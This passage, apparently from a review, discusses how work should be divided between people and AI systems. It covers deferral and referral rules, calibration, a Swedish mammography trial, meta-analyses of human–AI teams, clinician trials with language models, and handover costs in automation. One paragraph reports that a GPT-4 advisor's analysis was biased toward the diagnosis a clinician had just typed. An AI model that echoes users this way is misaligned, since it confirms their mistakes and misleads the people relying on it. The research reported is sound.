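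Suppose that people get half of the dogs and 95% of the household objects right. The system is 70% confident about a dog and 80% confident about a kettle. If it hands over everything below 72% confidence, it gives the dog to the person and keeps the kettle. Both choices are wrong, because the system has a better chance with the dog (70% against 50%) and the person has a better chance with the kettle (95% against 80%).

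*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes two ways to do better. In *conditional delegation*, people and the system settle in advance on the kinds of case in which the system is trustworthy, and everything outside those regions goes to a person. In *learning to defer*, a method proposed by Madras and colleagues, the system learns from data what the person is good and bad at. In a simplified version, the training program adds up the following quantity over many past cases and adjusts the system to make the total as small as possible:

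(1 − *d*) × system's error + *d* × person's error

Here *d* is 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. There is no benefit in passing on a case that the person would also get wrong, however low the system's confidence. The system also doesn't have to become good at cases it will always pass on, so it can specialise in the rest. After training, it should pass on a case whenever the person is more likely than the system to get it right.

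To learn that, the system needs a record of the person's answers across many kinds of cases. A new employee has no such record, and an experienced one may have improved since the data was collected. A system trained on a whole department's answers will also misjudge individual members, such as the dog breeder.

### Allowing for the person's workload

Neither method accounts for how much work the person already has. If the system refers 40 cases in an hour to someone who can handle 20 with care, the person's accuracy on all 40 may fall, which would make the estimate behind each referral wrong. The referral rule in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) takes this effect into account.

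Their example is a simulated radar screen with a batch of moving objects, each hostile or not. The automation examines every object first and estimates *p*, the chance that it is hostile. A false alarm costs 8 points and a missed threat costs 12. Let *w* be the number of objects the person receives, *T*(*w*) the share of hostile objects that the person then identifies, and *F*(*w*) the share of harmless ones that the person wrongly calls hostile. With these costs, and no charge for the referral itself, the expected cost of each choice is:

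Automation decides: the smaller of 12*p* and 8(1 − *p*)

Person decides: 8(1 − *p*)*F*(*w*) + 12*p*(1 − *T*(*w*))

The *referral index* is the first cost minus the second, or how much the team can expect to save by referring the object. For a given *w*, the best choice is to refer the *w* objects with the highest indices. The software does this for every permitted value of *w* and picks the value with the largest total saving.

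The table gives worked examples for three objects. The light workload uses *T* = 0.87 and *F* = 0.046, the rates for someone who follows the instructions perfectly. The heavy workload uses invented rates of 0.75 and 0.20.

| Chance that the object is hostile | Cost if the automation decides | Index, light workload | Index, heavy workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.17 | −1.07 |
| 40% | 4.80 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
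| 95% | 0.40 | −1.10 | −2.53 |

The object at 40% is the one to refer to the person, because there the automation is most likely to make a serious mistake whichever way it decides. The object at 95% should stay with the automation even when the person has time to spare. The model assumes that the person judges each object without seeing the automation's evidence, so a referral discards a nearly certain answer. The object at 5% is barely worth referring, and only when the person has little to do.

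To find *T*(*w*) and *F*(*w*), Kaza and colleagues had people classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two-minute rounds by following a decision tree. The results fitted fairly well with people taking about 12 seconds per object, and so classifying ten properly before the software labelled the rest more or less at random. A second group worked on batches of 30 objects under two referral rules. The "blind" rule sent the person seven randomly chosen objects each round. The index rule selected which objects to send, and rarely sent more than nine. Costs were significantly lower with the index rule (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

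Unsurprisingly, this shows that looking at the cases before assigning them works better than ignoring them, as the blind rule did. The experiment did not test a simple confidence threshold or let a person pick which objects to take over, so it cannot show that the automation chose better than its user would have. It also does not show that adjusting the number of referrals helps. In separate computer simulations, a rule that chose the objects carefully but always referred the same number did almost as well as the full version, and both beat the blind rule, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the right cases.

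The samples were also small. The researchers excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which left 18 of 28 people in the first experiment and 14 of 15 in the second. In a study of workload, the results of people who could not keep up matter most. Without those results, the estimates of *T*(*w*) and *F*(*w*) describe operators who cope fairly well, and a system that relies on these estimates could overload operators who cope less well.

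### When the confidence is wrong

All of these rules depend on *calibration*, which means that a system that reports 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. Suppose it reports 90% confidence on 50 blurred images but gets only 30 right, while a person would get 36. With a confidence threshold of 72%, the system keeps all 50 images and gets six fewer right than the person would have. Learning to defer fails in the same way if blurred images were rare in its training data.

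The referral index has the same weakness. If the automation rates an object at 5% when the true chance is 30%, referring it at a light workload would save about 2.9 points, but the automation calculates a saving of 0.17 and puts the object near the bottom of the list. When the operator is busy, the automation never refers it. The radar experiment could not expose this problem because the researchers built the simulation and could derive the probabilities from it.

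A system's overconfidence is also hard to discover. The system keeps the cases in which it has high confidence, including those it gets wrong, so no person sees these errors. People soon notice when the system is underconfident, because they get easy work. To detect overconfidence, somebody has to check a random sample of the cases the system kept, which uses some of the labour the system was supposed to save.

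If a system's confidence scores are all too high but harder cases still get lower scores, the designer can correct for this by moving the threshold for delegation, but no threshold will help if the scores no longer separate hard cases from easy ones. Fügener and colleagues tested a mild version of this by lowering the resolution of their images. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and a new group of people working alone averaged 48%. Letting the AI delegate still raised accuracy to about 63% with a threshold of 0.50, and almost any threshold gave better results than either the AI or the people alone. The AI's confidence scores were still useful for identifying which of its labels were likely to be wrong.

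That is encouraging, but the best threshold had moved from about 0.7 to 0.5, and the researchers could find the new one because they already had all the correct answers. A hospital that buys a new scanner won't have them for months or years.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest field test of a confidence threshold is the MASAI trial of mammography screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, software gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software's role in allocation was limited to determining whether a scan had one reader or two, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

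*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading. Their main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. But the researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the upper limit was just within that margin. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% with double reading, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly got a clear result.

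Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Reading every woman's scan once instead of twice would cut the work by 50%, so the figure implies that two radiologists still read only about one scan in eight.

The trial compared the software's rule with a fixed practice of reading every scan twice, not with radiologists' own choices about which scans deserved a second look, so it does not show that software allocates their time better than they do. The software also helped with the reading itself, by marking suspicious areas and showing its risk score. The extra cancers found may owe more to those marks than to the allocation, and the trial cannot separate the two effects. It does show that a hospital can use a score to decide where the second reader goes, and save a great deal of work, without a large rise in missed cancers.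 Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and a less experienced reader working alone might miss more.

Data from Norway give a rough estimate of how many cancers the threshold alone would miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gave AI scores from 1 to 10 to scans that two radiologists had already read. Of the 949 cancers found by screening, 69 had a score below 10, so MASAI's rule would have sent them to a single reader. In 21 of those 69 cases, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the cancer. If chance decides which radiologist gets the scan, single reading would miss about ten of these, or roughly 1% of the cancers found. That loss is small compared with saving nearly half the work, and the software's marks might prevent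 some of it.

The software was much less useful for cancers that the radiologists had missed. Only 40% of the 305 interval cancers had a score of 10, so a second reader would not have seen the other 60%. Some of those tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time of the scan, and both radiologists had passed them anyway. Still, an allocator can only direct attention to dangers it can detect, and this one missed many of the same cancers as the radiologists.

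The meaning of a score of 10 can also change between software versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two releases of one product on the same kind of scan. The older release, which had the same version number as the one used in MASAI, gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. An update can therefore halve the share of such cancers that score below 10, even if the rule stays the same. This update was an improvement, but a clinic would need its own figures to know that.

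Conditions at the clinic can also shift the scores. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system found more cancers than the first radiologist had. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset the threshold because the new scans differed too much from the earlier ones. They caught the problem because they were looking for it before using the scores to make decisions. If the system had already been assigning readers, the first sign might have been a change in the radiologists' workload or, much later, in the number of interval cancers.

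## Whether people improve on the system's advice

Most experiments on advice from intelligent systems concern decisions made while doing a task. In the MASAI trial, for example, radiologists read scans with the software's marks in view. Far fewer experiments test advice on *who* should do a task, as under IntelSys-Advises.

Whether a system recommends an answer or recommends who should do the task, the person it advises has to tell good recommendations from bad ones. A doctor told "this is pneumonia" and a doctor told "let the software read this scan" can each improve on the system only by rejecting bad recommendations far more often than good ones, as the break-even condition derived earlier requires. But rejecting a bad allocation sends the scan to the other team member, who may get it right, while rejecting a bad diagnosis helps only if the doctor then finds the correct one. However, a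 doctor judging a diagnosis can check it against the scan in front of her. Experiments in which the system recommends answers therefore show how well people judge recommendations, but not how well a team would score if the same system advised on allocation.

### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well the person did alone, the system did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the teams, the person made the final decision after seeing the system's output.

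The teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, the measure Johnson used), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. They did worse than the best single member.

| Experiments | Team compared with best single member (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
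| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| System better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, and the average gain on those tasks could be due to chance.

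It mattered more whether the person or the system was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment in which the set-up and the AI's accuracy, 73%, were the same for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the team got 69%, less than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone got 81% right and the team got 90%, more than either alone.

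A rough calculation, assuming the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, suggests that exactly one of them would be right on about 48 of every 100 reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases. That is better than chance, but always accepting the AI's answer would have been right in 69% of them. For the birds, exactly one would be right in about 36 cases in 100, and people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of them, compared with 61% if they had always kept their own answer. People therefore judged the advice much better on the task they were good at. But two tasks can't establish a general rule. People who favour their own answers regardless of the advice would also lose most when the system is the stronger member.

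This was the evidence as of 2024, and most of it came from systems older than today's language models. The averages also count all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a hospital or court may reasonably accept lower average accuracy to keep people involved if those people catch rare errors that would do great harm.

### The same shortfall with generative AI

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI only. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the best single member by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces that shortfall to 0.20.

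Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the other 88% could not show whether a team did worse than the AI would have done alone. Gains over people alone also tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which may mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished.

In the 2024 results, when the person was stronger than the AI, teams comfortably beat both members, with a gain of 0.46 over the better one. This was one of the more encouraging results, but it did not clearly reappear in the newer experiments. There, teams beat people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Since the person is the better member in the second case, the gain seems to have shrunk or disappeared.

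In the newer analysis, teams did better, even against the best single member, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work beforehand, and their small average gain could easily have been chance. The new association is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they regard the result as a hypothesis. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to divide.

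Language-model agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*. A second agent, from another company's model family, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers did the human checks themselves, and these were equally small. This is little checking for a literature this size, although random mistakes in reading papers would be unlikely to reproduce the 2024 pattern so closely.

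### Doctors with language models

Some of the best experiments comparing a professional, a language model and the two together on the same cases come from medicine. In an early one, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

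Physicians in that trial could use a chatbot as they liked. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnoses and set out where they matched the clinician's and where they differed. They tested it with 70 American physicians. Some saw the model's answer before giving their own, and others answered first and then revised.

Both of these trials scored doctors partly on their reasoning. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the clinician's top three diagnoses included the right one. The 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, worked through cases with both text and images. Those in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then change their answers.

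The last column below shows how much of the distance between the clinicians' score and the model's score the advice made up.

| Trial | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with advice | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, own answer first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% | 47–58% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% | 67–83% |
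| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

Everett and colleagues give the model's score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. Neither figure differs significantly from the clinicians' scores with advice, but the model's score is based on only 30 answers, so the trial can't show that advised clinicians are as good as the model.

Advised clinicians did not beat the model in any of these trials. They improved much more when the researchers controlled how the advice reached them, but the trials also differed in other ways. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that their unaided group had no competing reference sources, which probably made the model look more useful. All three trials used written cases in which somebody had already gathered the relevant facts. A model that does well on such cases may do much worse with a confused patient and an incomplete record.

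Advice can also take time. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, not how to diagnose them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

Pooling the clinical trials hasn't settled much yet. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria. Only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Together they suggest that advice makes a right answer 1.59 times as likely, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is wide enough to include a large harm or a large benefit. There are more studies of medical AI in general. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 of them, and *Large Language Models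 in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports their conclusion that AI usually improved clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. HIFA's *Nature*, a forum post that reproduces the abstract, adds that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

The shortfall arises even though doctors have knowledge that the models lack. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) combined doctors' diagnoses with those of language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups beat individual doctors, individual models, groups of doctors and groups of models. The doctors and models gave their answers separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Much of the doctors' knowledge may go to waste when one doctor has to weigh one suggestion.

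### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can misuse advice by accepting wrong recommendations (*over-reliance*) or rejecting right ones (*under-reliance*). The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that the person rejects. The rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from the other. A doctor who accepts every recommendation has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero. A warning that makes her more suspicious of the system will probably lower her over-reliance rate and raise her under-reliance rate.

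In 178 cases in the kidney trial, the clinician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, an under-reliance rate of 52%. Of the 69 answers that were initially right, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

The second figure understates over-reliance. About a quarter of the AI group's first answers were right, and 69 is about a quarter of all the answers that group gave. So the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone. The over-reliance rate should count only cases in which GPT-5's suggestion was wrong, so it must be higher than one in 69. The scoring also made it safer to accept advice, because clinicians could list three diagnoses and add GPT-5's without dropping their own.

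Even so, under-reliance (turning down good advice) clearly hurt the team's accuracy more than over-reliance did. If the clinicians had taken all 178 good suggestions and still lost only one right answer, about 90% of their answers would have been right, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone, the team's best member.

A much larger group of specialists made the same mistake. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. They also sometimes relied on it too much, and its suggestions made their performance worse when the AI was uncertain.

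Measuring over-reliance properly requires a baseline, since a person can agree with a wrong suggestion without having been influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only some consultations. The others served as the baseline.

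When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion presumably made the same mistake because the cases were misleading. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be over-reliance, and with so few cases even that could be chance. A study that showed the suggestion to every doctor would have reported an over-reliance rate of 55.8%, more than three times that difference.

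The assistant still helped on balance. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without. But the doctors had no other reference sources in either condition, and one of the three researchers' listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### The right to overrule at work

A bad override harms nobody in an experiment with written cases, but it loses a business money. Researchers have used business records to find out whether employees overrule software for good reasons.

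Kesavan and Kushwaha published a field experiment in 2020 with a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software used its data to recommend what to stock, and its merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, could override the recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha compared products for which the overrides took effect with products for which the software's decision stood, and found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average.

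That average combines two opposite effects. Overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage, when sales are still building up, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software learns from past sales. A part that fits a recent car model has few past sales to learn from, but a merchant may know how many of those cars will soon need repairs. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the records contain most of the relevant information, and the merchant's hunch mainly adds error.

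This experiment comes closer than the medical trials to testing who should have the last word, because it compared merchants' judgment with the software's decisions alone in the same business. It also suggests that the retailer could do better than either by letting merchants override recommendations only for new products. This allocation rule would depend on something the company knows about every product in advance, so merchants would not have to decide case by case whether to trust their own judgment.

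*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that workers hired with the help of a computerised test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer than those hired without it. Hiring should favour human discretion more, since managers meet the applicants. The study covered 15 firms that introduced the test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the most promising, and managers saw the colour but could ignore it. The firms adopted the test at different places at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it.

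Hoffman, Kahn and Li then looked at exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they saw something the test missed, their hires should have been at least as good as other managers'. They may have cared about something other than how long people stay, but the researchers found no sign that their hires were more productive either.

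All the managers in the hiring study could overrule the test, so the study can't show what the firms would have gained by following it every time. Managers who make many exceptions may also be worse managers in other ways that drive people out. And although exceptions did poorly on average, some may have been right. Still, the firms allowed exceptions because they believed managers knew better than the test, and the managers who made the most exceptions had the worst results.

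The two field studies also differ from the medical trials in what researchers can observe. In a trial with known answers, researchers can count the good suggestions that doctors refused, but in a business nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have worked out. A manager who wrongly overrules the hiring test for years may therefore never find out.

### Whether better design rescues advice

Defenders of advice can reply that these people were poorly equipped to use it. Nobody had taught them where the system fails, shown them how likely its advice was to be right, or made them think about the problem before seeing the advice.

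In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to automate training people on where an AI system fails. The software starts from records of how well people do alone, how well the AI does, and when people choose to use it. It searches for groups of similar cases in which people should start trusting the AI more or start ignoring it. A language model then describes each group in plain words, and people study the descriptions before they start work. They might learn, for example, to ignore the AI on pictures taken at night in heavy rain.

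The training raised the team's accuracy by 5.2% when people spotted traffic lights in noisy road images, but had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions from a standard test of knowledge. This may be because people can see rain and darkness at a glance, but can't easily tell which questions a language model will get wrong. People may also fail to learn what the training teaches. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, only half of the participants could correctly describe where the AI was weak, and that half performed better.

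Mozannar and colleagues also tried showing a recommendation beside each case to use or ignore the AI's answer. This is advice about whose answer should count, so it is closer to IntelSys-Advises than anything in the medical trials. On the multiple-choice questions, showing the recommendations without the training made performance worse. A person who can't judge the AI's answer has no obvious way to judge a second program's recommendation about it, and now has to weigh both.

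Training may matter more in medicine. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians had taken a course in using AI. Those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, a far larger gain than Goh and colleagues had found. But because both groups had taken the course, the difference measures the effect of having the model. Measuring the effect of the course would require giving the model to both trained and untrained physicians.

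A related objection is that the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and attributed the poor average result to this neglect. The argument is plausible, since someone who never finds out which recommendations were right can hardly learn when to trust them. However, feedback made no difference in the image study by Fügener and colleagues.

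*Showing uncertainty.* The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference in team performance between systems that displayed their confidence and systems that did not, although knowing when a system is unsure should help people decide when to doubt it. It found no significant difference for explanations either. The 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link when the team is compared with its best single member.

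Whether showing an AI's confidence helps people can depend on how it is shown. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails from eight templates, which an AI had ranked. Half saw the AI's confidence as a decimal number and half as a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

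| Email with a wrong first choice | What people saw for the first and second choices | Right with numbers | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24, or yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43, or yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

The traffic lights helped when they made the two leading replies look equal, because people then went back to the email. They hurt when a red light discouraged people from choosing the right reply. Neither format was better overall, and people found the work about equally demanding with both. Everyone saw uncertainty in some form, so the experiment can't show whether displaying it is better than leaving it out.

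The study does show people improving on the AI's advice, a result Markus and colleagues do not dwell on. Across all ten emails, people got about 92% right, while taking the AI's first choice every time would have got 80%. They rejected the wrong first choice about 84% of the time and the right one about 6% of the time, a ratio of more than 13 to one. When an AI is right four times in five, people need a ratio of only four to one to match its accuracy. The work was easy to check, because both the email and the possible replies were on the screen. People might have done as well without the AI, but the published results don't include a score for people working alone. Judging a kidney biopsy or a job applicant is different, because the person can't confirm the recommendation by reading more carefully.

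In other studies, showing people a system's uncertainty has changed their feelings more reliably than their results. Markus and colleagues cite one experiment in which showing high uncertainty significantly lowered people's confidence and their trust in the system. In another experiment they cite, showing the model's confidence as a percentage had little effect on how much people relied on the model once they knew its overall accuracy.

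Asking people for their own diagnosis before showing them the system's advice should make them harder to mislead, because they have already committed to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested several kinds of *cognitive forcing*, their term for making people think before they accept advice. Markus and colleagues report that these methods reduced over-reliance, but took more mental effort and were disliked.

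The same commitment makes people harder to correct, which seems to be the larger problem in medicine. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored 3 percentage points lower overall than those who saw the model's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant. In Liu and colleagues' 52 studies, gains were also larger when clinicians saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they made a judgment beforehand.

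When people answer before seeing the system's advice, their answer can also bias that advice. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis was biased towards the answer the clinician had just typed. A model influenced in this way will tend to confirm the clinician's mistakes. The simple remedy is to send the model the case without the clinician's answer.

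In the kidney trial, clinicians in the AI group had the right diagnosis in their top three only 25.4% of the time before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the group that never had AI. The AI group was somewhat less experienced, and chance may account for part of the gap. But clinicians who know that help is coming may also put less work into a first answer. If so, asking for one doesn't secure the independent judgment it was meant to, and the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% within the AI group exaggerates the benefit of the advice. The comparison between the two groups, which shows a gain of about 20 points, is then the better measure.

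Clinicians' attitudes to AI improved with both of Everett and colleagues' designs, by more than the difference in scores between the designs would suggest. The share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% before the session to 99% afterwards. This openness would help with under-reliance, but it wouldn't help clinicians tell which suggestions are wrong.

Rajpurkar takes the radiologists' results as a reason to give less advice. He proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. The system's confidence would decide who reads each scan, and most scans would be read without anyone weighing a recommendation. Because only clinicians who feel uncertain would get advice, it would not reach those who are confident but wrong, and the image studies found that people are poor at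 recognising those cases.

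## What it costs to change who is in control

Changing who is in control can cause enough mistakes to cancel out the benefit of better allocation, as in the earlier example with 20 extra handovers. How much a change hurts performance depends on the job, the person, and who starts the change.

### Why a handover is hard

Suppose software has run a pilot's fuel pumps for a minute and now returns them to him. He has to do three things before he is in control again.

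1. *Notice the change.* If he is busy with the radio, he may miss a switch that changes colour in the corner of the screen. Until he sees it, nobody is managing the fuel.
2. *Rebuild situation awareness.* He needs to know how full the tanks are, which pumps are running and which has failed. He also needs to know what the software was trying to do, or he may undo it.
3. *Resume control.* He has to move his hand to the mouse, choose a pump and see whether the tank level responds as he expects.

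Handing control from a person to software is usually easier than the reverse. Software that has been reading the tank levels all along already has the current data, and the pilot only has to notice the handover and stop. If he doesn't notice and the design accepts commands from both, the two may work against each other, as the pilot and autopilot did at Nagoya.

An aviator who starts the handover himself doesn't have to notice that control has changed, and he can look at the tanks before he flips the switch. This is an advantage of Human-Decides. IntelSys-Advises offers some of it if he looks at the tanks before he accepts.

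Human-factors researchers call the difficulty of taking back a task from automation the *out-of-the-loop* problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies stored rules). When the system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches software choose a route may take in less of the same map than someone who has to choose the route.

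The experiment varied how much control people had when working with the automation, not who assigned the work, so it supports this explanation of handover costs but doesn't rank the three arrangements. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) later explored levels between manual and fully automatic control as a way to keep people involved. By the same reasoning, an aviator who has to approve a handover might stay more alert than one who has it imposed on him, but clicking every red switch without thinking would not really be active processing.

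People can also lose track of the automation's state. A presentation by SA Technologies, a company that works on situation awareness, distinguishes awareness of that state from awareness of the system being controlled. One of its examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed while approaching Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have confused two modes, so that the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a typical approach speed of about 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending about four times too fast. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot in the wrong mode has to find out which mode it is in, as well as the aircraft's altitude.

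Waiting for the person to start a handover has its own cost, because the task stays with the wrong member in the meantime. Let *g* be the extra mistakes per minute during that wait, *d* the number of minutes by which the person is slower than the system to make the change, and *c* the extra mistakes that follow when the change comes without being requested. The system should start the handover when:

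*g* × *d* > *c*

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | *g* | *d* | Mistakes from waiting | *c* | Who should start the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work gets busier and the system could take a task | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | The system |
| Work gets quieter and the person could take it back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | The person |

Each minute without help does more harm when the team is busy, and losing a task takes little adjustment. In a quiet period, a short delay matters less, but the person who gets a task back has to go through all three steps. If these assumptions hold, the best initiator for the same team should depend on whether its workload is rising or falling.

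### When work gets busier, and when it gets quieter

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that pattern in an experiment with students, reported in *Effects of Human–Automation Authority Allocation on Multitasking Performance under Workload Conditions*. They used a flight simulation similar to the Army's, but with three tasks: tracking with a joystick, monitoring, and managing resources.

Researchers at Lingnan University first checked with 23 people that the heavy workload was really heavier. When the workload surged, accuracy on the tracking task fell from 76% to 55%, while performance on the other two tasks hardly declined. The researchers inferred that people under pressure deal first with events that need a single response and neglect continuous work. Tracking was therefore the best task for detecting whether help arrived in time.

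Another 69 people then worked under one of two arrangements as their workload rose and fell. In the *human-led* arrangement, the person decided when to delegate a task and when to take it back, as under Human-Decides. In the *shared* arrangement, the software detected changes in workload and took over or returned certain tasks itself.

Performance was better with the shared form when the workload rose from low to high, and with the human-led form when it fell from high to low. People also found the human-led form less tiring. Ge and colleagues also report that the shared form caused conflict between person and automation, and that people were slower to re-engage.

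The word "shared" does not settle whether people could refuse or reverse the software's changes, and Lingnan University's description includes no way to do so. If they could not, the shared form was IntelSys-Decides. If they could take a task straight back, it was closer to the hybrid in the robot-arm experiment, where the student could override the system. The conflict could have arisen in either case. People might have struggled for a task they could not have, or they and the software might have kept undoing each other's changes. In both cases the software made changes without asking first, so the experiment does not test IntelSys-Advises.

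The result for falling workloads fits the out-of-the-loop explanation, because the software hands work back to people when workload falls. The researchers suggest that people who had become detached from a task could not immediately regain awareness of it. The result for rising workloads is harder to interpret. The software mainly helped with tracking, so the shared form may have done better simply because it switched on useful automation that people in the other group left off. That would be a failure to delegate, and it would show little about how much the handover itself harms performance. Sebok and colleagues' method of matching one person's timing to another's could separate the two effects.

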